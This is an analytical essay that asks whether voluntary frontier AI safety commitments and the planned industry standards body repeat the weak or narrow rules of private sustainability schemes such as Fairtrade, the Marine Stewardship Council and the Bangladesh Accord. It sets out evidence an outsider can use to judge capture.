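# How to tell whether voluntary AI safety commitments repeat the weaknesses of private sustainability standards

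## Private standards, voluntary AI commitments and what counts as capture

A private standard is a rule of conduct that companies or other non-state bodies set and firms adopt by choice. Private standards govern how logging companies manage forests, how garment factories treat their workers and which palm oil may carry a "sustainable" label. Since 2023 the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have taken on similar rules. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. These promises are voluntary commitments because no law required them when the companies made them.

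Private standards for forests and factories have existed for about three decades, and their critics are unimpressed. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), based on ten years of research by the nonprofit, which grew out of Harvard Law School, concluded that many schemes adopt "weak or narrow standards". The AI commitments might have the same fault. To assess them, an outsider has to distinguish three complaints that are often confused: that a standard is weak, that it is narrow, and that the industry has captured it. Weakness and narrowness are mostly visible in the text, but capture is a claim about how the text came to be that way and needs much more evidence.

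### How a multistakeholder initiative works

Many of the best-known private standards come from multistakeholder initiatives, in which companies and civil society groups, sometimes with governments, jointly set and oversee the rules. Examples include Fairtrade International, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. These initiatives spread in the 1990s and 2000s, after exposés of sweatshops and of deforestation on indigenous peoples' land. The countries where the harm happened could not or would not stop it, and the multinationals' home countries did little about abuses abroad. So campaign groups that had been attacking the companies began writing codes of conduct with them. By 2010, on MSI Integrity's count, companies and campaigners had launched almost forty such international initiatives. Duke Human Rights Center and MSI Integrity's *The New Regulators*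 (2018) describes them as a "new category of regulatory institution", because they make rules for companies outside the usual government channels.

In a typical private sustainability scheme, a board with seats for industry and civil society adopts a standard, for example for coffee farms. A farm that wants to take part lets in auditors, who check it against the standard. If it passes, its coffee may carry the scheme's label. In schemes that govern brands or whole companies rather than production sites, the reward is membership. Most schemes also let people such as workers and neighbours report breaches, and in some the board can suspend or expel a member that refuses to correct them.

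These initiatives are meant to protect rights holders, such as farm workers, communities beside a mine, or internet users whose email a repressive government would like to read. Rights holders are easy to identify on a plantation but hard to identify when a product affects everybody. MSI Integrity notes that initiatives concerned with very large populations have dealt less directly with their rights holders, and it suggests concentrating on the most exposed communities. Frontier AI presents this difficulty because, if a model helps somebody make a pathogen, the people who fall ill may live anywhere and may never have used the model.

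More than 10,000 companies take part in multistakeholder initiatives. MSI Integrity names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook among them, so several of the firms behind the AI commitments already had experience with such initiatives.

### The AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

Seven companies made the earliest set of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, when the White House called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming), share information, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their systems can and cannot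 do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with the world's great problems. All eight commitments describe activities, and they don't include a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, filled that gap, at least on paper. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, and four more joined later. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the eight White House undertakings almost word for word and adds new duties. Each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and explain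 how the company planned to stay below them. If no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

The companies set their own thresholds, though they are supposed to do so "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". These actors don't have to agree to the result. The document doesn't define who counts as a trusted actor, and "as appropriate" leaves even the home government's role open. Companies do have to explain how they arrived at their thresholds, and a note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them, which gives outsiders some basis for checking. But the company also decides whether a model goes ahead, based on its own assessment of whether the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. According to the UK government's *New commitment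 to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, which would be an alternative to each company setting its own.

The companies then wrote frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from a developer's most capable models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had proposed the idea in 2023, before Seoul, and the first such policy appeared that September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey since updated, counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

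The company bound by these thresholds chooses them, does the measuring and can change them. Companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk depended on whether a model gave novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attack scenarios that Meta had drawn up. A model could plausibly cross one threshold and not the other. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the framework still uses the developer's own thresholds.

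The newest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it a formal version of industry self-regulation.

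The comparison with coffee and timber standards is inexact because different groups took part. Governments were involved in the 2023, 2024 and 2026 AI texts, unlike in many sustainability schemes. No campaign groups signed these texts, though such groups sit on the boards of nearly all multistakeholder initiatives.

### Weak standards and narrow standards

A weak standard requires little of those it covers, or lets them decide what it requires. For example, MSI Integrity looked at eight prominent supply-chain initiatives and found that more than half mentioned or loosely encouraged a living or fair wage, but only one required members to pay a living wage within a fixed time. A company could fully comply with most of these standards without raising anyone's pay.

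A narrow standard leaves out important harms, activities, companies or affected people. MSI Integrity found that certification under seven well-known schemes for coffee, wood and palm oil might cover only the first point of production. A product could therefore carry the label even if serious abuses occurred where workers washed, packaged or shipped it.

Narrowness and weakness are independent faults. A standard can set strict rules for farms but leave out warehouses, or it can mention every stage of the supply chain and require nothing at any of them. A narrow standard needs to cover more subjects, while a weak one needs firmer wording. MSI Integrity does not always separate the two. Its list of ways in which standards are too weak includes ambiguous language, procedures without enough detail and key rules that members may treat as optional, all of which are weaknesses in the sense used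 here. But the list also includes applying a rule to only part of a business or supply chain, which is better understood as narrowness.

### What it takes to show capture

Capture occurs when an industry steers a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. The concept comes from the study of government agencies. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, insist that the steering must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself", and they ask anyone who alleges it for three pieces of evidence. The accuser should state a benchmark for the public interest that others could dispute and show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wants, and show that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

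The bar for calling something capture is deliberately high. Carpenter and Moss concede that it will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are much more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to get rid of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that the agency would come to share the railroads' view in time. The letter shows that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture, but it does not show what the Commission went on to do, although writers have quoted it as proof of capture ever since. Evidence that an industry gained from a rule does not prove capture either, because the gain could come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence,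 mistakes, or a rule that serves the public and also happens to suit the companies.

*Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) draws on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that groups that lose in a rule-making are more willing than the winners to call the process captured.

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement, and weak if industry influence has reduced the rule's benefits without eliminating them. (Weak capture is different from a weak standard.) Early theorists mostly worried about firms that used regulation to keep competitors out. The complaint about private standards is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms make rules less strict or less costly for themselves.

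Their test needs some adapting to fit a voluntary commitment. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests the intent of statutes as one workable benchmark for the public interest. A voluntary commitment has no statute behind it, so the benchmark has to come from the aims the companies endorsed at Seoul, an international norm, or an argued position on how much risk the public should bear. The test also requires a shift away from the public interest, which is hard to identify when a company writes its own rule from scratch. The starting point can be an earlier version of the policy, a draft, or a proposal that the drafters turned down. Industry action needs no separate proof, because the industry wrote the document. An outsider still has to show intent, meaning that the company chose the laxer wording for its own benefit and knew that the public would be worse off.

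### Other reasons for a weak standard

In AI, the most obvious alternative explanation is ignorance, because nobody can write a precise limit for a danger that nobody knows how to measure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces a passage in which Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by pointing to a "nascent and evolving understanding" of frontier risk. The Seoul signatories kept the freedom to change their approaches for much the same reason. The argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted flexibility would write the same thing. Tracking the wording over time helps distinguish the two explanations, because if ignorance was the reason, the wording should become more precise as measurement improves.

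Strict standards can also do harm, sometimes to people other than the companies. MSI Integrity, itself a critic of lax standards, warns that schemes which charge producers the whole cost of certification may lead employers to spend less on safety and may shut out the poorest farmers. Disclosure by AI developers raises a similar problem. The Seoul text lets companies withhold information whose publication would increase risk, and few people would want a developer to publish a working method for getting round its own safeguards. But the same sentence also lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. When a company withholds something, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it is protecting the public or itself.

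A voluntary standard binds only those who sign it, so its drafters accept weaker terms to get more signatures. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the Seoul text, which had to suit companies from the United States, Canada, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China. It is not obvious whether a stricter text with five signatories would have done more good. Still, a compromise can hide capture. If one company refused to sign until the others softened a clause, and did so to escape a duty that it knew the public needed, that would be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition. Outsiders rarely see the negotiations, so they can often establish that a standard is weak, but only occasionally that anybody captured it.

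An outsider can largely tell whether a voluntary AI commitment repeats the weaknesses of private standards by asking six questions. Its coverage shows whether it is narrow, and the strictness of its thresholds and duties shows whether it is weak. Evidence of capture, if there is any, is most likely to appear in who wrote the standard and how it was revised. It always matters whether compliance is verified and whether companies change their conduct, since a firm rule that no company follows protects people no better than a vague one.

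1. Who wrote the standard, and who could block it?
2. Which harms, models and companies does it cover?
3. How demanding are its thresholds and duties?
4. How has the text changed since publication?
5. Who checks compliance, and what follows a breach?
6. Did companies act differently because of it?

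## What sustainability schemes show about weak and narrow standards

MSI Integrity asked similar questions of forty multistakeholder initiatives and concluded that they had failed as a way of protecting human rights. Its evidence about their standards is more specific than that conclusion and more useful for judging AI commitments. Many of the rules were sound, but the weak ones tended to cover matters where compliance would have been expensive.

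### How the study worked

The 40 initiatives come from a database that Duke Human Rights Center and MSI Integrity researchers compiled over two years. An initiative qualified if it set standards for its members, applied them in more than one country, dealt with matters that affect human rights, and gave at least two kinds of stakeholder a place on its main decision-making body. The researchers found 45 and later removed five for consistency with the final research, according to MSI Integrity's *Standard Setting MSIs*, the database's introductory page. Two-fifths of the 40 deal with farming, forestry or fishing. Only one, the Global Network Initiative, is specific to technology companies.

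The Kimberley Process, a scheme against "blood diamonds", is not among the forty, because companies and campaign groups take part only as observers. The AI commitments would not have qualified either, since civil society groups have no vote on them.

MSI Integrity, which began in a Harvard clinic, worked with that clinic between 2010 and 2017 to develop a checklist of more than 400 indicators of good design. They tried it on ten prominent initiatives, each of which took 100 to 150 hours of research. MSI Integrity lacked the resources to do this for all forty initiatives, so for the 2020 report its staff used the checklist as a guide and examined different samples for different questions. They also drew on fieldwork, including 129 interviews with people who lived or worked at sites an initiative covered in Cameroon and the Philippines. All forty initiatives had the chance to review the data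 about themselves, and 21 responded.

These are the six main findings, with the figures that MSI Integrity gives for them:

| Subject | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | National policies and company memberships | At least 16 of 23 national action plans on business and human rights refer to the initiatives, and 13 of the world's 20 largest companies take part, but campaign groups have begun to leave |
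| Participation | Initiatives that disclose who sits on their boards | 13% give affected people a seat, and none gives them a majority |
| Standards | Eight supply-chain initiatives in detail, others as examples | One sets a deadline for paying a living wage, and two address the way brands buy from suppliers |
| Monitoring | The ten oldest and ten newest initiatives | None has procedures that deal with the full range of problems people face in reporting abuse |
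| Remedy | All forty | 27 have a complaints procedure, 7 disclose the outcomes of particular complaints, and 3 require the harmed person's views on the remedy |
| Impact | The twenty oldest | 5 had directly measured their effects on rights holders in the previous five years |

Campaign groups are supposed to make up for the absence of workers and villagers. But MSI Integrity found that they were short of time and money, often disagreed among themselves and usually needed company support for any major reform. It still thinks the initiatives are good places for companies and their critics to learn from each other, but it objects to governments and shoppers treating membership or a label as a guarantee. MSI Integrity recounts that one of the forty initiatives certified a garment factory in Pakistan as safe three weeks before a fire there killed nearly 300 workers.

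### Where the rules were weak

Most of the ten initiatives in the study's trial mainly had rules that MSI Integrity considers adequate, meaning public, compulsory, verifiable, consistent with international law and applicable to a member's whole business. All eight supply-chain initiatives refer to at least some of the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. The initiatives also had weak rules, mostly about changes that were expensive or hard to make, such as higher wages and prices, freedom of association and freedom of expression.

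The living wage is the best-documented case. Of the eight supply-chain initiatives, only Fairtrade International sets a deadline for reaching one, and only for textiles. A textile company that pays less must agree with workers' representatives on a plan to reach a living wage within six years. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil requires a plan but sets no deadline.

The Rainforest Alliance's rule was the most intricate. A living wage for all workers was one of a group of advanced criteria, and a farm had to meet half of that group by its sixth year of certification. The farm could choose other criteria and stay certified indefinitely without paying a living wage. Anyone who searched the standard for "living wage" would have found the phrase, but they would have had to work through the scoring rules to learn that it was optional.

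Not knowing what a living wage would be doesn't explain the missing deadlines very well. Fairtrade and the Rainforest Alliance both belonged to a coalition that had published a method for calculating living wages, with figures for 26 cities or regions by the time of the study. The explanation is more plausible in places without a figure. MSI Integrity accepts that brands would face practical difficulties but has "little doubt" that committed brands could overcome them, an opinion the study doesn't test.

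The Global Coffee Platform set some of its minimum requirements very low. A farm could meet them while child labour was still "happening", as long as the children were not part of the regular workforce and somebody was encouraging the farmers to send them to school. It could also meet them while paying wages late. The platform describes its code as a baseline below those of schemes such as Fairtrade, and an entry-level standard that many poor farms can meet has some value. But the better practices were only aspirations, so the code did not require a farm to go beyond the minimum.

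The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights are weakened by their qualifiers. Oil and mining companies drew them up with governments and campaign groups after several large firms were implicated in violence at extraction sites. Under the principles, companies should urge governments to investigate abuses "where appropriate", and should monitor how security forces use company equipment "to the extent reasonable". The principles define neither phrase, and the guidance others have written is optional. A conscientious company can read these clauses strictly, but one that wants to avoid a dispute with its host government can comply by doing very little. The Seoul commitments on AI use "as appropriate" in much the same way.

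The Global Network Initiative is the closest of the forty to the AI commitments, because its members include Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It tells internet companies what to do when a government demands a user's data or the removal of content. Since no company could contest every such demand, each may choose which to challenge by weighing several criteria, including how severely people's rights might suffer and what the challenge would cost. MSI Integrity points out that no guidance limits the weight of cost. A company could therefore knowingly contribute to a human rights violation because it judged resistance too expensive, and still comply with the rules. Outsiders would be unlikely to find out, because the initiative requires very little disclosure of these decisions.

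### Where the rules were narrow

The Marine Stewardship Council certified fish as "sustainable" for well over a decade without any rule on labour. From June 2014, journalists published a series of reports on slavery in the seafood industry, and that August the council's board said it would add forced labour to its standard. The eventual rules covered forced and child labour but left out related abuses such as withheld wages and excessive hours. Nearly sixty environmental, labour and human rights organisations called this scope "unacceptable". The rules excluded fishing operators convicted of forced or child labour in the previous two years, and those that did not disclose their policies on it. Only some companies on shore were subject to on-site labour checks.

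According to MSI Integrity, the council said it stopped there because it feared that broader labour standards would drive out existing members and put off new ones. It may have been right, and a scheme with no members protects nobody. But its reason has nothing to do with which abuses were worst or what fishing crews needed.

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative is narrow in another way. It requires countries to publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay them, in the hope that citizens can then stop officials from stealing the money. It does much less about how governments spend the revenue, and critics cited by MSI Integrity worry that campaigns for transparency have crowded out more ambitious ones. Its requirements also apply to only some of the governments involved. Fifteen rich countries, many of them home to large extractive companies, supported the initiative and helped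 make its decisions, but their only obligation was to endorse it publicly. In 2017 the United States repealed a rule that made listed extractive companies disclose their payments to governments, but kept its seat on the board.

Supply-chain standards have a similar gap. Of the eight initiatives, only Fairtrade and the Fair Labor Association had rules on how brands should buy, even though low prices and short deadlines push factories towards unpaid overtime and unsafe buildings. In a 2016 ILO survey of more than 1,450 suppliers in 87 countries, over a third had accepted orders below the cost of production. Producers also paid for certification under all seven schemes that offered it. For small palm oil farmers in Indonesia, getting certified for the first time, including preparation, cost 5 to 14 per cent of annual revenue, while certified oil sold for only 1 to 4 per cent more than ordinary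 oil.

MSI Integrity accepts that a scheme may not cover everything, but wants it to justify its limits and be open about them. The Global Network Initiative, for example, used to describe its mission as protecting privacy and free expression in the technology industry generally, although its rules dealt with government demands and left out issues such as targeted advertising. Shortly after MSI Integrity raised this in October 2019, the initiative rewrote its mission statement to match its rules, which made the standard's limits clearer to readers without widening its scope.

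### Why companies kept their autonomy

MSI Integrity attributes this record to companies preserving their autonomy at every stage. In designing the initiatives, they avoided standards that workers could enforce in court and complaints bodies with independent authority over members. In governance, reforms that threatened companies' profits usually needed those companies' consent. In implementation, enforcement depended on members' willingness to cooperate, and a company that disliked a finding could dispute it at length or leave the initiative.

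According to the study, the business representatives acted as they did because their firms had to make money, not because they were scheming. The initiatives also had reasons to keep the rules easy enough for more companies to join, since many relied on members' fees, and donors liked to see membership grow.

This account fits the evidence, but I doubt that an outsider could establish capture by the test that Carpenter and Moss propose.

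The weak rules cluster where compliance costs most. That pattern would appear if companies had captured the standards, but it would also appear if campaign groups with little leverage had conceded what companies minded most in ordinary bargaining. The Marine Stewardship Council comes closest to showing capture because it stated its motive. Even so, the evidence indicates that the council anticipated its members' objections, not that fishing companies pressed it to leave crews unprotected.

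Fransen and Kolk (2007) argued in *Global Rule-Setting for Business* that the word "multi-stakeholder" is used both for schemes that give outside groups a real part in governing and for schemes that merely consult them. Readers therefore learn little from a list of participating organisations until they know what those organisations can decide.

The Forest Stewardship Council is a harder case for reformers because its formal rules are unusually fair. The World Wide Fund for Nature and other large campaign groups launched it in 1993, after a United Nations summit failed to produce a treaty on deforestation. Its statutes divide members into social, environmental and economic chambers with equal voting power, and require geographical diversity on the board.

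Moog, Spicer and Böhm (2015) examined the Forest Stewardship Council's first two decades in *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*. They found that the council had persuaded different sectors to agree on new forestry standards, but had not transformed commercial forestry or halted tropical deforestation. They blamed market forces and the gap in resources between companies and campaign groups. An equal vote is worth less to a group that cannot afford to attend meetings. MSI Integrity quotes the paper's observation that the council's growing complexity made it "increasingly difficult to engage meaningfully", especially for smaller groups from poorer countries. Disappointed groups may leave, and the scheme then loses much of its legitimacy.

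### What defenders reply

Bennett Freeman led the process that produced the Voluntary Principles, co-founded the Global Network Initiative and sat on the boards of two more of the forty schemes. In a reply to the study published by the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, he says it is premature to call such schemes unfit for purpose. He says their founders meant them to supplement governments that could not or would not act, never to replace them. In his account, the standards were a first baseline, agreed by people who in most cases had never met, and law was supposed to reinforce them when it could.

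Freeman disputes few of MSI Integrity's facts. He concedes that the Fair Labor Association suffered from having no trade unions on its board, that the Voluntary Principles lacked outside transparency and accountability, and that people thought the Global Network Initiative's remit was wider than it was. He mainly disagrees with MSI Integrity about what to compare the schemes with. They fall far short of reliably protecting human rights, but look much better compared with having no rules at all, which Freeman thinks was the alternative. He also notes how hard it is to prove that a scheme has prevented a violation.

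His defence depends on voluntary rules not getting in the way of binding ones, but the history of his own initiative raises doubts about this. Before the Global Network Initiative existed, a bill in the US Congress would have let internet users sue companies that helped repressive governments, with fines of up to $2 million and prison terms for violators. According to MSI Integrity, lawmakers added a safe harbour to the bill after the initiative's launch. Bills change for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the initiative weakened the bill, but the possibility is a reason to include effects on legislation in any assessment of a voluntary scheme.

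In an article excerpted on MSI Integrity's *Ethical Certifications* page, the law firm Leigh Day agrees that certification alone does not protect human rights, but expects the schemes to keep a role alongside public regulation.

The study's evidence also has limits. Much of it comes from written rules, and MSI Integrity acknowledges that a scheme may do better or worse in practice than its procedures suggest. MSI Integrity says that measuring the real effects of forty initiatives was well beyond its capacity. The eight supply-chain initiatives were prominent and had strong membership, so they are not a random sample, although one might expect leading schemes to be better than average.

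The researchers began with trends they had noticed over ten years, then dropped or refined any that did not apply widely. This is a sensible way to find common faults, but it could easily miss common strengths. The organisation had also decided by 2020 to campaign for businesses that workers and communities own and govern, and its report attributes the schemes' failure to the corporate form itself. Readers who don't share that view can still use the evidence about particular clauses, which anyone can check against the standards.

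### Two answers to the Rana Plaza collapse

The study compares schemes from different industries, so it is hard to separate the effect of who controls a standard from the effects of other differences. Bangladesh offers a closer comparison because two rival safety schemes covered the same industry there. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed, killing more than 1,130 people and injuring about 2,500. One analysis cited by MSI Integrity found that very thin profit margins had encouraged Bangladeshi suppliers to economise on safety. Clothing brands set up both schemes within three months of the collapse.

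The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was an agreement between brands and trade unions. More than 200 companies, many of them European, eventually signed it, and it covered roughly 1,600 factories. Unions and companies had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, which had a chair from the ILO. Fewer than thirty companies, mostly North American and including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered several hundred factories. Its board had company representatives and outside experts but no union seats.

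The two schemes had similar written requirements for factories. Both sent engineers to inspect for structural, electrical and fire hazards, using a common technical standard based on Bangladesh's building code. Both were narrow, since neither aimed to raise wages. The Accord did more to regulate buyers' conduct. It required signatories to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable for their suppliers, a kind of duty missing from most of MSI Integrity's eight supply-chain initiatives.

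The larger difference was in enforcement. A union could take an Accord company to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award. In 2016 the global union federations brought cases against two brands for failing to make suppliers fix hazards in time. Both cases settled, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. Alliance members had made their promises to one another, so workers and unions had no comparable way to hold them to account.

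In *When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility*, Donaghey and Reinecke (2018) treat the Accord as a form of industrial democracy, in which workers' representatives share control, and the Alliance as corporate social responsibility, in which companies act on workers' behalf. By 2018, each scheme reported that its factories had fixed around nine in ten of the hazards that inspectors had first identified. The similar results suggest that control by companies does not always produce weak standards.

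Later evidence also favours the Alliance. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) ran a randomised experiment with the Alliance in Bangladeshi factories. In some factories, the buyers enforced a legal requirement for safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied more with the law and became slightly safer, without measurable harm to the business.

The comparison is imperfect because the schemes had different members and factories, some factories supplied brands in both, and each scheme reported its own progress. Still, it suggests that companies can run a demanding standard by themselves when the hazard is visible, an independent code defines what counts as safe, and a recent disaster has drawn wide attention. Union control mattered most when a company broke its commitments. It may also have helped the Accord last. The Alliance closed at the end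 of 2018, while unions and brands negotiated successors to the Accord and later extended the model to Pakistan.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Other researchers have already applied lessons from these schemes to AI. Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, look to sustainability certification because buyers face a similar problem in both fields. They cannot tell from a finished shirt how the factory treated its workers, or from an AI system's output how its developer built it. Auld and colleagues (2022), in *Governing AI through Ethical Standards*, use the history of private governance to distinguish several reasons for writing such rules. Companies may want to fend off regulation, push governments towards rules they like, or set an example that changes what people expect. At the time, Auld and colleagues thought that AI ethics standards were mostly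 attempts to push governments towards rules that companies liked. The same text can serve any of these purposes, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone which one its drafters had in mind.

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the coffee or clothing industries, which is partly an advantage. An outsider can read the dozen or so published frontier safety policies and follow each company's conduct, which nobody could do for every farm that sells certified coffee. But each firm also has more bargaining power, because an agreement may achieve much less if one leading developer leaves.

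AI commitments also come without a product label, so there is no safety mark that shoppers would pay extra for or that a certifier could withdraw. MSI Integrity's warnings about misleading labels are therefore less relevant to AI than its account of the Global Network Initiative, whose members improve their reputations and perhaps gain some relief from political pressure. Legislators, business customers and journalists are the people most likely to overestimate an AI commitment.

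The Accord would be difficult to copy even if companies were willing. Garment workers knew which factories endangered them, and they had unions that could bring a case. The people whom a frontier model might harm have neither that knowledge nor such unions. Someone else would have to act for them, perhaps a government, an insurer or a public-interest group with a contractual right to sue, but none of these would know the danger as directly as a worker who sees a cracked wall.

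The harms that frontier safety frameworks address are also rare and potentially enormous. A scheme that gets nine in ten coffee farms to stop an abusive practice does a great deal of good, but a developer that contains nine in ten dangerous models may still allow a catastrophe. Several years without one would not prove that the developer's safeguards work. Measures of AI risk are also much less settled than measures of building safety. Most unsafe factories stand for years too, but engineers know which defects make a building fall down, so the Accord and the Alliance could count repairs without waiting for another collapse.

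Finally, AI developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, including how their models were trained and what unreleased abilities they have. Inspectors in Bangladesh could measure a column and compare it with a building code that the brands had not written. An outsider judging whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, however, may have to ask its developer for access to the model, the test results and the definition of "too dangerous".

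## Who wrote the standard and who could block it

Developers supply many of the definitions in AI safety standards, so an outsider should first find out who drafted one and who could have blocked it. This takes four steps.

1. List everyone involved, and separate those who drafted the text, paid for the work or voted on it from those whom the drafters only consulted.
2. Find out who had a veto. The voting rules may give somebody one, but a company also has a veto in practice if the scheme would collapse without it, and so does an official whose signature it needs.
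3. Compare each draft with the next and with the final text, noting every change to a duty, a deadline or the scope.
4. Find out who asked for each change, using written comments, minutes, letters and the accounts of people who were there.

None of these records proves capture by itself.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of participants | Who had access to the drafters | Whether the drafters listened |
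| Voting rules | Who could pass or defeat a text | Whether every voter had the staff and money to take part |
| Accounts and donor lists | Who could cut off the money | Whether a funder ever threatened to |
| Successive drafts | What became stricter or laxer, and when | Who wanted the change, and why |
| Comments and minutes | Who asked for a change before it happened | Whether the drafters made it for that reason |
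| Insiders' accounts | Motives and private threats | Whether the insider is right, or has a grudge |

A seat in the drafting group without a vote is little evidence of influence, because the drafters can listen to whoever holds it and change nothing. Listing a campaign group as a participant can even make it look as if the group agreed to the text when it may have opposed it. A company with no seat can still get what it wants if whoever signs the document listens to it.

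The fourth step is the hardest. If a company asks for a looser deadline and gets it, the drafters may just have found the argument convincing, or a university may have asked for the same thing. The evidence linking the change to the company is stronger when the new text copies wording that only that company used, or when the drafters give the company's objection as their reason.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

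Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they would do so "without government oversight". They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

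The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, it would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into detailed standards of practice. The working group is still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does now. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026. Who could dismiss him matters more than his background, and the authority's charter ought to make that clear.

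Federal supervision was part of the idea from the start. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, proposed a federally supervised version in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own proposal on 14 July. According to Claims Journal (2026), a board of independent technical experts would review models, industry would pay and the federal government would oversee the body. Companies would at first volunteer models for review up to thirty days before release, but once the process was shown to work, review would become a condition of deployment in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that by mid-July the heads of all three companies had argued in writing for regulation of frontier AI.

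Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar government proposal. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports, and the companies turned to a body without federal oversight. That oversight could have provided a way to make review compulsory.

It is unclear how much Meta influenced this. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke to President Trump in the week of 17 August. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised against the idea. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Trump placed the call and Zuckerberg did not ask him to scrap the plan but argued that appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. That could have nearly the same effect as having no regulator,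 because a board that dislikes regulating might do very little.

Another opponent was David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, who wanted a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. According to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, Sacks said in August that the film association had prevented more intrusive government intervention by promoting standards. People rarely state that motive so openly. Like Olney's letter about the railroads, though, his statement shows what one man with a stake in the outcome hoped for, and Sacks may well have believed that the public would be better off too.

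The press accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, and the government plan was still under discussion after Zuckerberg's call. They establish that opponents had access to the president before the plan stalled, but they don't establish which opponent, if any, stopped it. The record is somewhat kinder to the three companies, which had asked for the supervision that their plan later lost. (A company can ask in public for something it expects never to get, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

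Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has a different complaint. He fears rules that shut out competitors, and The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, quotes him accusing the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Yackee's point about the losers in a rule-making is a reason to treat this complaint with caution. The exclusion of rivals is still worth recording, because a rule that only the richest developers can afford to follow might protect those developers more than the public.

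### FINRA and the regulator behind it

Like the planned authority, FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms and 630,000 registered representatives. But it gets its power from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which reviews changes to its rules. American law also requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to join. A broker that dislikes a rule therefore can't leave and keep trading, and one that FINRA expels loses its business.

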